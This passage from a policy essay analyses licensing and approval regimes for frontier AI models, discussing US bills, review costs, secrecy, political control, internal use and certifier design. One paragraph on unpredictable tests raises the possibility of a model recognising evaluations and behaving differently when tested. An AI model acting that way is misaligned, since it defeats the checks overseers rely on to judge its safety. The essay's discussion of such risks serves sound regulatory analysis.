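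Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out how such a regime might work for the largest AI projects. The developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring after that. The first approval addresses dangers that arise before release. The certifier cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so it would have to rely on the developer's plans, security and record with earlier models.

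Developers could also avoid the first approval by training models without applying for it. An earlier US Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee advanced chips and rented computing infrastructure as well as models. Records of who uses large amounts of computing power would make secret training runs easier to find.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI, for four main reasons:

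- The product is hard to define. A pill stays the same after approval, but developers and customers keep modifying a model and connecting it to new tools.
- Nobody can list all the possible harms or give them reliable probabilities.
- Harm can spread from a model's users to other people, so a trial with a few users may not stay contained.
- Different companies may train a model, adapt it, host it and build products with it, and a licence for one of them may miss what the others do.

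Both federal bills try to address the first problem with rules on substantial modifications. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights and allowing new kinds of fine-tuning as possible examples. Such rules help when one developer makes a large change, but not when thousands of customers each make a small one.

The second problem is harder. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking account of both probability and size. This is the earlier formula for the approval bar, put into words. An assessor can apply it only if it can estimate the numbers, and two competent assessors could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

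Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, but they think governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. Ziosi similarly argues for SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Waiting makes sense if the evidence arrives before a disaster, but nobody can promise that it will. A government could reduce the risk by starting with a few well-understood dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and adding others as tests improve.

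### Cost, entry, secrecy and political control

Reviews delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. In the running example, testing every applicant is worth 0.25 per application. If a model is useful for one year before a better one replaces it, a 30-day review loses about 0.06 per application in benefits from safe models, and a 90-day review loses about 0.17. The longer review would therefore need a detection rate of about 85%, instead of 75%, to be worth as much as the shorter one. The extra 60 days could help evaluators elicit a model's full abilities, but would not be enough for a laboratory trial with hundreds of people.

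Compliance costs can also keep small companies out of the market. A $10 million cost is 1% of a $1 billion budget but only 0.1% of a $10 billion one. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by exempting developers below its spending thresholds. The exemption becomes riskier if training gets cheaper, because an exempt company could then build a model as dangerous as those of the companies the bill covers. As introduced, the bill lets the government raise the thresholds by regulation but has no provision for lowering them.

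Secret standards are also a problem because a developer cannot prepare evidence for a standard it has never seen, so good applicants may look no better than bad ones. The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under the executive order, the NSA both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on mistakes. It also finds no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

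Secrecy is useful, though, because a published test can become predictable, as the driving cycle used to test Volkswagen's cars was. If a certifier kept only the tasks secret, as suggested earlier, cleared outside assessors could check them. Confidentiality also matters to developers because they would be handing over valuable trade secrets. The executive order includes a promise of confidentiality, and the FRONTIER Act calls for a secure way to submit reports.

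Recent examples support the objection about political control. According to a Tech Policy Press commentary, the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute, and the company sued. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable, which in practice made the model unavailable to the public. CNA reports that the company had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Cato Institute warns that this kind of control can restrict speech and access to information more than pressure against particular kinds of speech does.

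Officials could use a licensing power to punish critics or favour friends. But the government took Fable offline without a licensing law. The Institute for Law & AI calls the export controls a "de facto licensing regime" and argues that they make legislation urgent. A statute could limit political control by requiring a published standard, written reasons and a right of appeal.

Who must go to court affects how strong that limit is. Anthropic's draft makes the government persuade a judge before it can stop a model, and bars every other agency from suspending one. The model therefore stays available while the judge decides. Senate negotiators have discussed letting companies challenge a government decision in court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If the government's order is already in effect, the model stays blocked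 during the challenge.

Going to court first also changes the approval bar. If a judge stopped a model only when it was more likely than not to be dangerous, a model would stay available whenever the belief that it is safe was above 0.5. In the running example, the certifier wants a belief of at least 0.8, and a model with a belief of 0.6 causes an average loss of 1. Anthropic's requirement that the risk be imminent could widen the gap between the judge's bar and the certifier's. Judicial review protects developers from political abuse but lets through some models that a fair-minded certifier would refuse. A temporary suspension with a quick hearing would reduce the resulting losses.

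### Models used inside the company

A licence for release does not cover models that a developer uses only for its own work. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, so the harm did not depend on selling anything to customers. Developers also use unreleased models to write code and do AI research.

The gap also weakens the release decision. Suppose a dangerous model does 4 units of harm after release, and would still do 1 unit if the developer used it only internally. Refusing a licence therefore prevents only 3 units. The approval bar falls from 0.8 to 0.75 because refusal prevents less harm, even though the model is no safer. A strict licence could also encourage a developer to keep a doubtful model in-house, where it might earn money by speeding up research.

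The American AI Security Act applies before release or deployment, and the executive order offers access before a developer shares a model with trusted partners. The FRONTIER Act goes further, defining catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing or using a model, and developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use one internally. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state.

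Audits can examine a developer's monitoring and security while work is under way, whereas a single approval before release comes too late. But auditors need access to internal records, and one who visits once a year could miss a model that the company trains, uses and replaces between visits. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Amodei has proposed outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". These evaluators would see more, but Boeing's experience suggests that their pay and careers should not depend on the developer they evaluate.

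### Design choices that follow from the theory

A certifier should require developers to register planned tests and report every run, including abandoned ones. It can then correct for best-of-*n* reporting and see when a developer reports only its weakest attempt at elicitation. This assumes the certifier can discover unregistered runs, for instance from computing records or staff reports. The law must also require a minimum amount of testing, because a developer that has to report every run could otherwise respond by running fewer tests.

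Unpredictable tests are most useful when an applicant or its product might behave differently when tested. The certifier can draw from a large pool of tasks, change the setting and repeat some tests after release. This works only if the model can't recognise the new tests as tests, or behaves the same way when it does. The tests must also measure the danger in question, and outsiders can't judge whether they do if the certifier keeps everything secret.

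To deter concealment, the expected penalty must exceed the developer's expected gain. If hiding a result saves a developer 5% of its annual turnover, a maximum fine of 3% would not deter it even if discovery were certain. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed 50% of turnover. Loss of approval can deter much more than a fine because it takes away the gain. Both penalties deter only if developers have a clear duty to disclose and there is a real chance that somebody will find the missing evidence. Heavy penalties for honest mistakes could lead developers to submit every document they have, which would make the problem of bulky files worse.

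Applicants should not choose their assessors or control their pay. The certifier could follow the Gujarat model, funded by fees from all developers. This assumes that enough qualified assessors exist and that the body paying them wants accurate results. An agency under pressure to approve a favoured company's model could influence assessors just as a developer can. Fixed fees and assignments that officials cannot easily change would help, as would publishing how often each assessor's findings fail a repeat test.

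Conditional approval lets a certifier learn from limited use before it allows wider release. Suppose the first stage exposes people to a tenth of a dangerous model's 4 units of harm, and has a 50% chance of revealing the danger in time to prevent the rest. The expected loss from approving that model falls to 2.2, and the approval bar falls from 0.8 to about 0.69. But the bar stays at 0.8 if the danger does not show up during the first stage. WLRN reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut down advanced systems. That would make a second decision easier to enforce. But a shutdown comes too late once a developer has published the model's weights, because other people can keep running their copies.
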